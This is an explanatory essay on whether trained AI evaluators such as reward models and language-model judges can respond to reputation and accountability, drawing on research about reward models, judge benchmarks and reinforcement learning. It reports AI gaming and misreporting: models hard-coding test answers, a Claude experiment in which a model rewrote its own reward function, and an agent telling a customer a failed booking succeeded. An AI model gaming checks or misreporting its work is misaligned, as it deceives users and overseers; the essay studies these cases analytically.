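# Do trained AI evaluators have incentives that reputation and accountability could act on?

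## AI evaluators, and how reputation and accountability work on human ones

An AI evaluator is a trained model that judges other work. Its verdict may be a score, a ranking, or a decision to pass or fail. Developers use AI evaluators where no answer key exists and people are too slow or too costly. For example, a user may ask an open question about law, business, science or health, and a language model searches the web and writes a report of several thousand words. Nobody has a correct report to compare it with. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) attributes the difficulty of judging such a report to the many ways it can succeed or fail (its facts, its coverage of the evidence, its citations, its handling of contradictions). What matters also varies from question to question, so a single reliable check rarely exists.

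*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades research reports. For each question, one model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a second model, the judge, rates the report on each criterion from 1 to 10. The system rescales the ratings to 0 to 1 and takes their weighted average, so a report with rescaled ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 on criteria weighing 5, 3 and 2 scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the report-writing model, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model therefore learns from the judge's mistaken ratings as readily as from its correct ones.

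People take part mainly at the start. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions, and at least three experts judged each pair. Those comparisons trained the model that writes the rubrics. The main part of its reward was +1 when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher and −1 when it did not. After that training, the system can score new reports on new questions without the experts.

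A university that hired a freelance examiner to do the judge's job would have a senior colleague re-mark a sample of her reports, ask her to explain the marks that looked wrong, and stop sending her work if she kept getting them wrong. The re-marking is an audit, a later check of a verdict by a more reliable or more expensive method. An accountability safeguard rewards or penalises an evaluator for what such checks find. A reputation safeguard makes the evaluator's future standing or work depend on its visible record. Whether either safeguard could affect the judge in Lv and colleagues' system depends on how the two work on the examiner and on what kind of thing the judge is.

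### Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model is a network that has learned from human comparisons to give a piece of work a single score. To build one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The training data are pairs. People read reports A and B and pick the better one, and training pushes the score of their choice above the score of the other. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a person would prefer A:

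P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the probability is 73%. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%, so a score means very little until it is compared with another report's score. The formula also determines how much each example changes the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight on each correction as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the human choice. If the model gave A a 73% probability, the weight is 0.27 if people preferred A and 0.73 if they preferred B. After training, the reward model scores each pair of question and report in a single pass, with no written reasoning. It is then a frozen evaluator, one whose weights no longer change, whatever the consequences of its verdicts.

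A language-model judge reads the work and writes its verdict in words or numbers, often after some written reasoning. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another system for training report writers, receives the question, the report and one criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the system divides by 4. For a factual criterion, the prompt includes a warning not to give credit for merely mentioning related topics. None of these inputs tells the judge what its score will lead to. But the prompt is ordinary text, so whoever writes it could add a sentence about the consequences, which makes a judge easier to inform about them than a reward model. Experiments would have to show whether the information makes any difference.

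Both kinds of evaluator make many mistakes on long reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 evaluators on 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question. On pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the best judge (GPT-4.1) picked the better report in 92% of cases and the best conventional reward model in 68%. Putting four reports in the right order was much harder, and the best judge succeeded in 61% of cases and the best reward model in 48%. The sets are close calls by design, with reports of similar length and quality, and newer judges may well do better. A more serious limitation is that the "right" order came from two other language models working from detailed rubrics. Human checkers who had doctorates or were working towards them then removed the cases where they completely disagreed. The test therefore measures agreement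 with a better-equipped judge, which might favour judges over reward models.

Developers know about the errors and have remedies. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups reward models and judges as "learned evaluators" and lists corrections for a bias towards length, ensembles of reward models whose disagreement signals doubt, and repairs that use examples on which the evaluator failed. All of these alter the evaluator or discount its scores. The university instead influences its examiner through what she stands to gain or lose.

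### What a good record is worth

Suppose the examiner can skim a report instead of checking its sources, and that skimming saves her effort worth 100, once. Suppose also that a good record brings her 20 more a year than she would earn without it, starting next year, and that one careless report destroys the record for good. She values money less the later it comes: each year's delay multiplies its worth to her by 0.9. The record is then worth

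20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180.

Skimming gains her 100 and loses her 180, so care pays. If she is less patient, with a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the same record is worth only 20 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 80, and skimming pays. The break-even factor is five sixths (about 0.83). In general, care pays when the one-off saving is smaller than the yearly premium multiplied by d / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor. Economists who study repeated dealing use conditions of this form. The condition doesn't include honesty or professional pride. An examiner who has those will also take care at 0.8, but because of them rather than her reputation.

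This calculation overstates the effect of reputation in two ways. First, it assumes that clients always notice carelessness. If they notice only half of it, the expected loss at a factor of 0.9 drops to 90, which is less than the 100 she saves by skimming. Second, it assumes that her career never ends. With seven years left to work, her record is worth about 94 to her, still less than 100, and she needs at least eight years left for care to be the better choice. An examiner close to retirement has little to lose from a damaged reputation, and someone with only one report to mark has nothing to lose from it.

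Credit rating agencies are the best-known evaluators to have cited their reputation as a safeguard. After the subprime crisis, when critics accused them of being deliberately lax towards structured products, the agencies replied that laxity would put their reputation at too much risk. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled this argument formally and found that it holds only under certain conditions. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model the value of an agency's reputation as depending on its fee income, the default risk of what it rates, the competition for analysts and expectations about the future, all of which change with the economy. The examiner's calculation has the same weakness, since each of its terms can change even if she does not. An agency that starts rating a new kind of security also has no record in it to lose,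 although its record elsewhere may suffer.

### Expecting to explain a judgment

Accountability can influence an examiner before anyone has rewarded or penalised her. Psychologists define felt accountability as the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a judgment to somebody else. In the classic review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability into several questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing.

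There is good evidence that accountability can improve human evaluators' judgments. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, 247 students rated simulated subordinates on video, a task close to the examiner's own job, and those who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that when professional regulators felt accountable, they took longer over a case, recalled its facts better and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. Such tests on professionals are rare, as most accountability experiments used students in laboratories. The literature is still large, and the review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments.

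Whether accountability improves judgment depends heavily on how it is arranged. Philip Tetlock, co-author of the 1999 review, told Beck (2017) in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. It helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If the examiner knows that the senior colleague likes long reports, she may give long reports higher marks. If the colleague queries a mark she has already handed in, she will put much of her effort into defending it. Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability can also make people attend more to details that carry little information.

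A university could also choose whether to check the examiner's method (whether she opened the sources) or her results (whether her marks agree with the senior colleague's). Checks on method can become empty routine. Checks on results encourage people to manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers recall that H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only when earnings rose from the previous year, so managers shifted the timing of shipments to make them rise. Without an answer key, even a check on results only compares one judgment with a better-informed one.

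Tetlock and Mellers also point out that when the evidence for two answers overlaps, analysts will make errors however strong the pressure on them. Pressure can only change which errors they make, by shifting how much evidence they need before they raise the alarm. Liu and colleagues found that a lack of up-to-date knowledge was a common fault in AI judges, and a judge with that fault would need current information more than pressure.

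### Four conditions for a safeguard

Both safeguards can fail on the examiner, and the failures show what they depend on. If the university charges the cost of her bad marks to somebody else's budget and leaves her record clean, skimming costs her nothing. If it audits her in secret and changes her pay without her noticing, she will go on marking as before. She may know all about the audits and simply not mind losing the work, because she dislikes it and has money. Or the university may identify its examiners by numbers and draw new numbers every term, in which case a bad record belongs to nobody by the time anyone acts on it. To work, then, a safeguard needs four things:

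1. A consequence of the verdict falls on the evaluator.
2. The evaluator's behaviour can depend on that consequence, through foresight or through learning from earlier ones.
3. The evaluator favours some consequences over others.
4. Something identifiable persists from the verdict to the consequence.

Nobody bothers to list these four conditions for a person, because an ordinary employee meets them all without any special arrangement. For the judge of research reports, each condition needs an argument. The judge's score alters the report-writing model and may mislead a reader, but neither of those is a consequence for the judge. Consequences for the judge could include a change to its own weights, its withdrawal from service, or a poor published accuracy figure, though it is far from obvious that all three count as consequences.

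Whether an evaluator's behaviour depends on the consequence is a different kind of problem. A human examiner can anticipate an audit and learn from the last one. An AI judge with frozen weights cannot update them in response to past audits, so an audit can influence it only through the text it is given. "Favouring" an outcome can mean anything from having a considered preference to having a tendency left by past scores, and much of the dispute about trained evaluators is over how much of this range safeguards can affect.

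Persistence may be harder to establish than it looks. The run that wrote the verdict ends when the verdict is complete. The weights last longer, but many copies of them can mark reports at the same time. The product name can outlive several sets of weights, and the company can outlive the product. A developer may also retire a model long before it has served the eight years the examiner needed to build a record worth protecting.

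### Three senses of "incentive"

The phrase "has an incentive" causes much confusion. The claim that the judge has an incentive to favour long reports could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The remark may mean that favouring long reports scored well while the judge was learning, so training strengthened the habit. This is selection pressure, the tendency of training to keep whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the model represents the score. Zhang and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense. In one of their examples, from work by Sun and Kazakov, a model was rewarded when items it had looked up appeared in its answer, so it could get the reward by making one search, copying an item and stopping. Claims about this kind of incentive describe which behaviour the reward favours. They require no assumptions about what the model foresees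 or wants, and the evidence for them comes from training runs.

Saying that an AI judge has incentives may also mean that it responds to consequences it is told about. For example, its marks would change if the prompt said that an audit will follow, or that a low score will lead the developer to retrain the report writer. A frozen judge could do this, since only its input has to change. One test is to give the judge the same report with and without the added sentence. A difference in the marks would not show that the judge was responding to the consequences, because it might be reacting only to the wording, as it might to any stern sentence about audits. This is cue sensitivity, a change in verdict caused by wording or context regardless of what the verdict will bring about.

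The strongest claim is that the judge pursues a goal, such as staying in service, and that giving long reports high marks serves that goal. People usually talk about the incentives of employees and rating agencies in this sense, which also appears in writing on AI safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, discusses relying on AI advisers as regulators rely on human experts, and its arguments include deference to AI systems "that have an incentive to be truthful". Evidence for a goal would have to show the judge pursuing the same end in different ways as its circumstances change, including ways that training never rewarded.

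The three senses relate to the four conditions differently. Selection pressure can make a judge's behaviour depend on consequences through learning, but only while its weights can still change. If a judge's response to stated consequences is more than sensitivity to cues, its behaviour seems to depend on those consequences through foresight. Only a goal clearly gives the judge a reason to favour one consequence over another. Even then, an audit next year might not influence the judge if its goal concerns only the report it is currently judging, or if the developer will have replaced it by then.

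## The view that evaluators are measuring instruments

The simplest answer to whether a frozen evaluator has incentives is that it has none, because nothing that follows from a verdict can reach it. The evaluator turns text into a score, and the score depends on two things:

score = f(weights, text)

Some judges also choose their words partly at random, but nothing else affects the score. If the university makes audits ten times as likely and the penalty for a bad mark ten times as large, the examiner's expected penalty for skimming rises a hundredfold, so she has good reason to open more of the sources. If the university does the same to the judge, the weights and the text stay the same, and so does the score. Only a mention of the penalty in the prompt could change that. Likewise, the owner of a thermometer that reads two degrees too high can adjust the scale or buy another one, but cannot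 deter it from misreading.

People who hold this view claim only that an evaluator's behaviour cannot depend on consequences for itself, whereas reputation and accountability both require that it does. They can accept that evaluators are complex, and that a judge may have billions of weights and write a page of reasoning before its verdict.

### A rubric built as an instrument

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) describe their judge for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, as a "frozen, reward-free measurement instrument". In their main test, an agent handles customer requests for shops and airlines, and a program checks whether it succeeded by comparing the final database with the correct one. They call the result of that comparison the reward. "Reward-free" means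 that the judge scores the agent without using that result, and is not a claim about the judge's incentives.

The outcomes did shape the rubric, however. The judge, a small frozen model, first scored records of the agent's work using a general-purpose rubric. Quinn and colleagues then had a model read the cases in which the verdict disagreed with the true outcome and propose a better rubric. After several rounds, they chose the rubric that agreed most often with the outcomes of 26 further records. It matched 20, compared with 17 for the original. The chosen rubric had five named criteria, including one that required the agent to have fulfilled the request. They then fixed its text and removed randomness from the judging, so the same record always receives the same verdict. The process is similar to marking a thermometer's scale against known temperatures and then leaving the scale fixed.

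On 62 new records, 52 of them failures, the general-purpose rubric passed 9 failures and the new one passed 6. In all three of the extra failures the new rubric caught, the agent had sounded confident about something it had not done. In one, the booking tool returned a payment error, and the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The paper describes the improvement as roughly half, but it is a third, and three disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in four. A judge can fit the description of an instrument and still be a poor one. With the new rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 real successes and was right 77% of the time, while failing every record would have been right 84% of the time.

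### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Quinn and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions. Developers also train evaluators by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for thousands of verdicts. An evaluator trained this way has plausibly come to want the reward, in which case it is wrong to compare it to a thermometer.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that the supposition rests on a misunderstanding of what reward does. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm towards it. The robot may later work out that the button controls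 its training. But pressing the button itself would only make it more inclined to press buttons, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that pursues reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people whose main aim is genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours pursuing the reward, the goal and red objects. Similarly, if a judge receives +1 whenever it agrees with an expert, then checking the facts, imitating the expert's taste and pursuing the +1 might all score equally well during training.

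Sam Ringer (2022) made the same case in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* by going through the procedure step by step. The model acts many times, a separate program scores what it did, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights based on the scores. The model receives nothing at any stage. Ringer replaces the familiar picture of a dog that sits for biscuits with one in which a trainer asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. The later dogs sit on command although no dog has ever had a biscuit. He concludes that people should think of reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentivisation.

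His best evidence is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. An agent that wanted the reward, and knew it came from the coin, would have gone left. A judge that learned to favour long reports because the experts' favourites happened to be long could go wrong in the same way.

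If Turner and Ringer are right, reinforcement learning is part of how an evaluator is made. The rewards explain its habits, much as adjustments at the factory explain where the marks on a thermometer are. Once the weights are frozen, the habits remain, but no further rewards shape them. A later audit therefore has no more influence on an evaluator trained by reinforcement learning than on one trained without it.

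Turner and Ringer both acknowledge limits to their arguments. Turner's covers only training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. Ringer accepts that training would favour a model whose internal goal closely tracks the reward, and so could produce one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, went further in a comment on Turner's essay. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better if it chooses the actions it expects to lead to reward than if it simply tries to do the task, and that training will therefore select for choosing actions this way.

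His objection is serious for evaluators because their training labels contain mistakes. Suppose the experts prefer the worse report in 10% of pairs, always because it is longer. A judge that assesses quality perfectly agrees with them 90% of the time, while one that predicts their choices can reach 100%, so training favours the second. That judge might only have absorbed the experts' taste, which would make it a miscalibrated instrument. But if it works out in each case which verdict will earn approval, its beliefs about audits could change its verdicts even after its weights are frozen. Experiments on reward-seeking could test whether trained models reason this way.

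### What Turner has revised

Language models now often cheat at their tasks. A model asked to write a working program may instead write the answers to the tests into its code. People call this "reward hacking", and some asked Turner whether it refuted his 2022 claim. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he replied that the phrase covers two behaviours. Specification gaming is meeting the letter of a badly specified task in a way nobody intended. Reward optimisation is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. His claim concerned only reward optimisation, and he thinks almost all the observed cheating is specification gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a related distinction and warns against guessing at causes. Catching a model cheating at chess, without studying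 how it was trained, does not show that a faulty training reward taught it to cheat.

A judge that rewards citations without checking them is gaming its specification, which is consistent with the instrument view. It would be much harder to explain a judge as an instrument if it tried to alter the record of its own accuracy.

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. He puts the number of modifications at 8 in 33,000 trials. His argument does not depend on the exact count, since ten times as many would still be only about one trial in 400. The bigger weakness is that a model could leave the reward function alone and still choose every action for the reward it expects. Turner says that there are no experimental data on this and no reliable way to test why a model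 acted as it did. His conclusion that language models are not literally trying to maximise reward should therefore be qualified with "as far as anyone can tell".

He has also withdrawn one of his earlier arguments. He used to argue that reward could become a system's primary goal only if the system began to seek it early in reinforcement learning, before it had a concept of reward. People, for example, come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

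This is one of three reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that models may have learned from their training data the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may act it out once they identify themselves as such systems. The third is that models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably get one to prioritise reward by instructing or training it to.

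He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible case of a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and that, across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximise reward. To refute his second prediction, which concerns the cause, the result would also have to appear in a model trained on no text about AI, persist after stereotypes about misbehaving AI were removed, or come with a credible analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

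These conditions are demanding, and a system could fall well short of them and still cause concern. For example, a judge that put reward first in 30% of cases would not refute either prediction. Some readers of Turner's later essay also questioned whether the distinction matters much in practice. One pointed out that there will presumably be no reward signal to overwrite after deployment, so a system that pursues the signal itself may be hard to tell from one that does whatever would have scored well.

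### Correcting, testing and replacing

If evaluators are instruments, the remaining safeguards are the ones that engineers use. One is calibration, which corrects the readings against known values. Quinn and colleagues' judge passed 11.5% of failures and 20% of successes. For a new batch of similar tasks, a developer can therefore estimate the agent's true success rate from the share of records that the judge passes:

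true success rate = (share passed − 0.115) / (0.200 − 0.115)

If the judge passes 8 of 62 records, the estimate is about 16%. If it passes 9, the estimate is 35%, and if it passes 7, the estimate is below zero. The formula is correct but of little use when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure.

Tests on known cases can expose a judge like this before anyone relies on it, provided they include both cases where the verdict should change and cases where it should stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges both ways, with edits that left the relevant quality alone and small edits that altered it. When the judges were compared at a high level of steadiness, the scores were 0.945 for keeping the same verdict when quality had not changed and only 0.319 for responding when it had. An instrument that always gave the same reading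 would also score very well on the first measure. The known cases need checking too, because a judge can agree with many of their labels without assessing quality. In five public collections of verdicts, a program that looked only at surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of best practices for language-model judges, applies the general standard from measurement theory that a measurement is valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the concept it is supposed to measure.

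A developer can also replace a bad evaluator. The prospect of dismissal gives the examiner a reason to take care, but replacing an instrument helps only if the next one is better. Scores from the old and new evaluators also may not be comparable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines this problem with a panel of eight judges that includes four successive releases of one company's model. A developer who switches evaluators halfway through a project should run both on the same work for a while, as a weather station does when it changes thermometers.

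Audits are also useful, but less so than they are for people. If the university re-marks a random 5% of the examiner's reports, she has reason to take care over all of them, since she can't tell which ones it will pick. Re-marking 5% of an instrument's verdicts corrects those verdicts and provides data for calibration, but the other 95% don't improve until somebody acts on that data. Developers who use audit rates that work for human staff may therefore be checking too little.

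Reputation gives a frozen evaluator no incentive to be accurate. The examiner guards her record because it affects her later earnings, but future earnings play no part in how a frozen evaluator computes a score. Even after ten years of excellent results, the damage a mistake would do to its reputation does not make the evaluator less likely to make one. A published record can still help buyers choose between evaluators, and it may matter a great deal to the company that sells one.

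### Thermometers in the sun

Cue sensitivity can make a judge seem like more than an instrument, because a change of wording or format can alter its verdict on the same work.

But thermometers also respond to things they are not supposed to measure. In direct sunlight, a thermometer reads higher than the air temperature because the sun heats the thermometer itself. Meteorologists avoid this error by putting their thermometers in the shade. The error has a cause, but that doesn't mean the thermometer has an incentive. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats judges as measuring instruments too. Before comparing a judge with people, it checks whether the judge's ratings stay consistent when the prompt varies, and it estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation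 reflects such differences and the other 30% is measurement error.

The reply is a good one, but it can explain too much, because a defender could dismiss any change in a verdict as a disturbance, like sunlight on an instrument. Sunlight counts as a mere disturbance because it raises the reading by the same amount whether or not anything depends on the reading. A judge's response to news of an audit should have to pass the same test. If a stern sentence about an unrelated matter lowers the judge's marks just as much, the news is only a disturbance. If the marks follow the stated consequences through many different wordings, and reverse when the consequences reverse, a disturbance becomes hard to believe as the explanation. Experiments that tell judges what will follow from their verdicts can look for this pattern.

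A language-model judge also differs from a thermometer in that it can read about a fine. Ringer's observation that the model never sees the reward describes ordinary practice, but a developer can give the model the reward as an input, as a reader of his post remarked. A network that chooses between two levers, and has its recent rewards among its inputs during training, can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It will keep doing so after its weights are frozen, provided it still receives the rewards. The instrument argument is therefore strongest for a reward model that receives only a question and a report, and weaker for a judge whose prompt contains the results of its own past audits.

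## The view that the incentives lie in the training process

A judge with frozen weights cannot react to a penalty, but if a developer feeds the penalty back into training, the training process produces a slightly different judge. After many rounds, the judge's habits may have changed a great deal. People who hold this view say that the training process has the incentives and that the frozen judge only carries the results. They can accept Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. But they think the thermometer comparison overlooks the fact that a thermometer's owner has to work out every adjustment himself, whereas a training process finds the adjustments from only a score for each verdict.

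### Training a judge on its own verdicts

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge only if there is a way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) got around this by building pairs of answers in which one was deliberately made worse. They took 17,000 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each request, a language model wrote a distorted version, and its answer to that version became the worse of the pair. They added 5,000 mathematics problems, where the worse answer reached a wrong result. Every pair therefore had a known right verdict, although no person had compared the answers.

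This recipe can produce wrong labels. An answer to a distorted request will sometimes be as good as the answer to the original, and the training then penalises a defensible verdict. The judge may also learn mainly to spot answers that miss the question, which is easier than comparing two answers that both address it.

For each training case, the judge reads the request and both answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. It does this several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so the attempts can reach different verdicts. A verdict that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and any other verdict gets 0, regardless of the reasoning.

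A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization turns these rewards into changes to the weights. It compares each attempt with the others on the same case:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge makes four attempts and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the whole first attempt, including its reasoning, more likely and the other three less likely. Whitehouse and colleagues used five attempts per case, so when only one was right, it had an advantage of 2 and the other four had −0.5 each.

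If all the attempts are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the verdicts, however bad they were. An examiner fined four times for the same mistake would probably learn from the fines, but this method needs at least one success to compare the failures with.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the reward to reduce a well-known fault: many judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Before training, the smaller of their two models, with 8 billion weights, did so in 44% of cases on one benchmark. They showed the judge every pair in both orders during training and, in one version, rewarded it only if it was right both times. A judge that always picks the first answer gets an average reward of 0.5 under the simple rule, which rewards each correct verdict separately, and nothing under the stricter one. On the same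 benchmark, the judge trained with the simple rule still reversed 37% of its verdicts. With the stricter rule it reversed 29%, and the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39% to 44%, while its accuracy in a single order hardly changed. On a second benchmark, reversals fell only from 28% to 26%.

The larger judge, with 70 billion weights, scored as follows before and after training:

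| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (agreement with people's choices) | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness (finding the correct answer) | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval (right in both orders) | 52.2 | 69.3 |

The gains are large except on the first row, where the labels came from people's preferences. There, training raised the smaller judge's agreement with people by about 4 points but made almost no difference for the larger judge, which had not trained on any human preferences. The RewardBench score is also slightly inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version to keep. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, beat the trained judge on every test except RewardBench.

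Other developers have since built judges on the same principle. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained one to judge long reports, using tools to look up evidence before it decides. It earns extra reward for choosing the right tool only when its verdict is also right, so it gains nothing by searching for show. A language model produced the training pairs by answering each question once with a source document and once without. On test pairs made the same way, the judge was right 91% of the time, compared with 54% for a rival called RRM-7B. On two outside benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5% and RRM-7B 78.1%. The lead may have shrunk because looking things up helps less with the short answers in those benchmarks. But the judge may also have learned to recognise answers written without a document, which is a narrower skill than judging reports.

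In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models as judges on a large model's verdicts. The large model wrote several judgments of each case, and the developers discarded those that disagreed with the known label before training the smaller models on the rest. One of the smaller models improved from 23% to 63% on JudgeBench. In training, it makes little difference whose verdicts the developers check, whereas fining one human examiner would not make another more careful.

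### A causal test for agents

All this shows that training can change verdicts in the direction of the reward, but the claim that the training process *has* an incentive is stronger and needs a definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one based on cause and effect. Starting from the idea that agents act for reasons, it defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation, so a judge's policy is how it gets from a report to a verdict. A firm that sets its price to make a profit fits the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and block it does not, because a wider pipe would not have produced a bigger rock.

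Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. It goes right. Now the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Both adaptations are evidence that the mouse is an agent.

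The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. If she hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice, the mouse has no reason to adjust, because its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Someone could similarly ask whether a system responds to audits for their own sake or only because of something that audits lead to.

The result of this test depends heavily on when the change is made. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy, which it may adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which it can't. The mouse may learn of an early change through repeated trials, while a person usually only needs to be told.

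A thermostat is an example of a system whose behavior is already fixed. It turns on the heater when the room is cold. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn on the cooler when the room is cold and make the room colder. It does not adapt to the change, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

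Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems made by reinforcement learning. They argue that the training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because it no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

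The test gives clear results for a judge like J1. If the developers had swapped the labels, so that the answer to the distorted request counted as the better one, training would have produced a judge that preferred such answers. A judge already trained on the original labels would still prefer the answers to the undistorted request. But if the university raises the fine for bad marks without the labels changing, even a newly trained judge will be no different.

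This last case also shows the limits of the view. A training process adapts only to changes that affect its rewards. If long reports began to mislead readers, a program with the old labels would keep producing judges that favour long reports until somebody noticed the harm and changed the labels. That person is also part of the agent, by the reasoning applied to the thermostat's designers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. The edge of the training program is a convenient boundary for the agent, but other boundaries are defensible.

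The guarantee for their method of finding agents also depends on strong assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change. Real training doesn't achieve that. For example, a judge that perfectly optimised the stricter J1 reward would never reverse a correct verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, but the actual judge often did. Training processes are only approximately agents, and it is easy to overstate how reliably they produce the behaviour they reward.

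### A critic that keeps learning

The training process is easy to distinguish from the trained evaluator when training ends before the work begins, but some evaluators keep learning while they work. A common design in reinforcement learning pairs an actor, which chooses what to do, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each possible action will bring. The critic is a trained evaluator, and Kenton and colleagues use this design as one of their examples.

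In their simplified version the actor makes one choice. That choice changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accuracy, and its score is

−(actual reward − predicted reward)²

for the action that the actor took. A perfect prediction scores zero.

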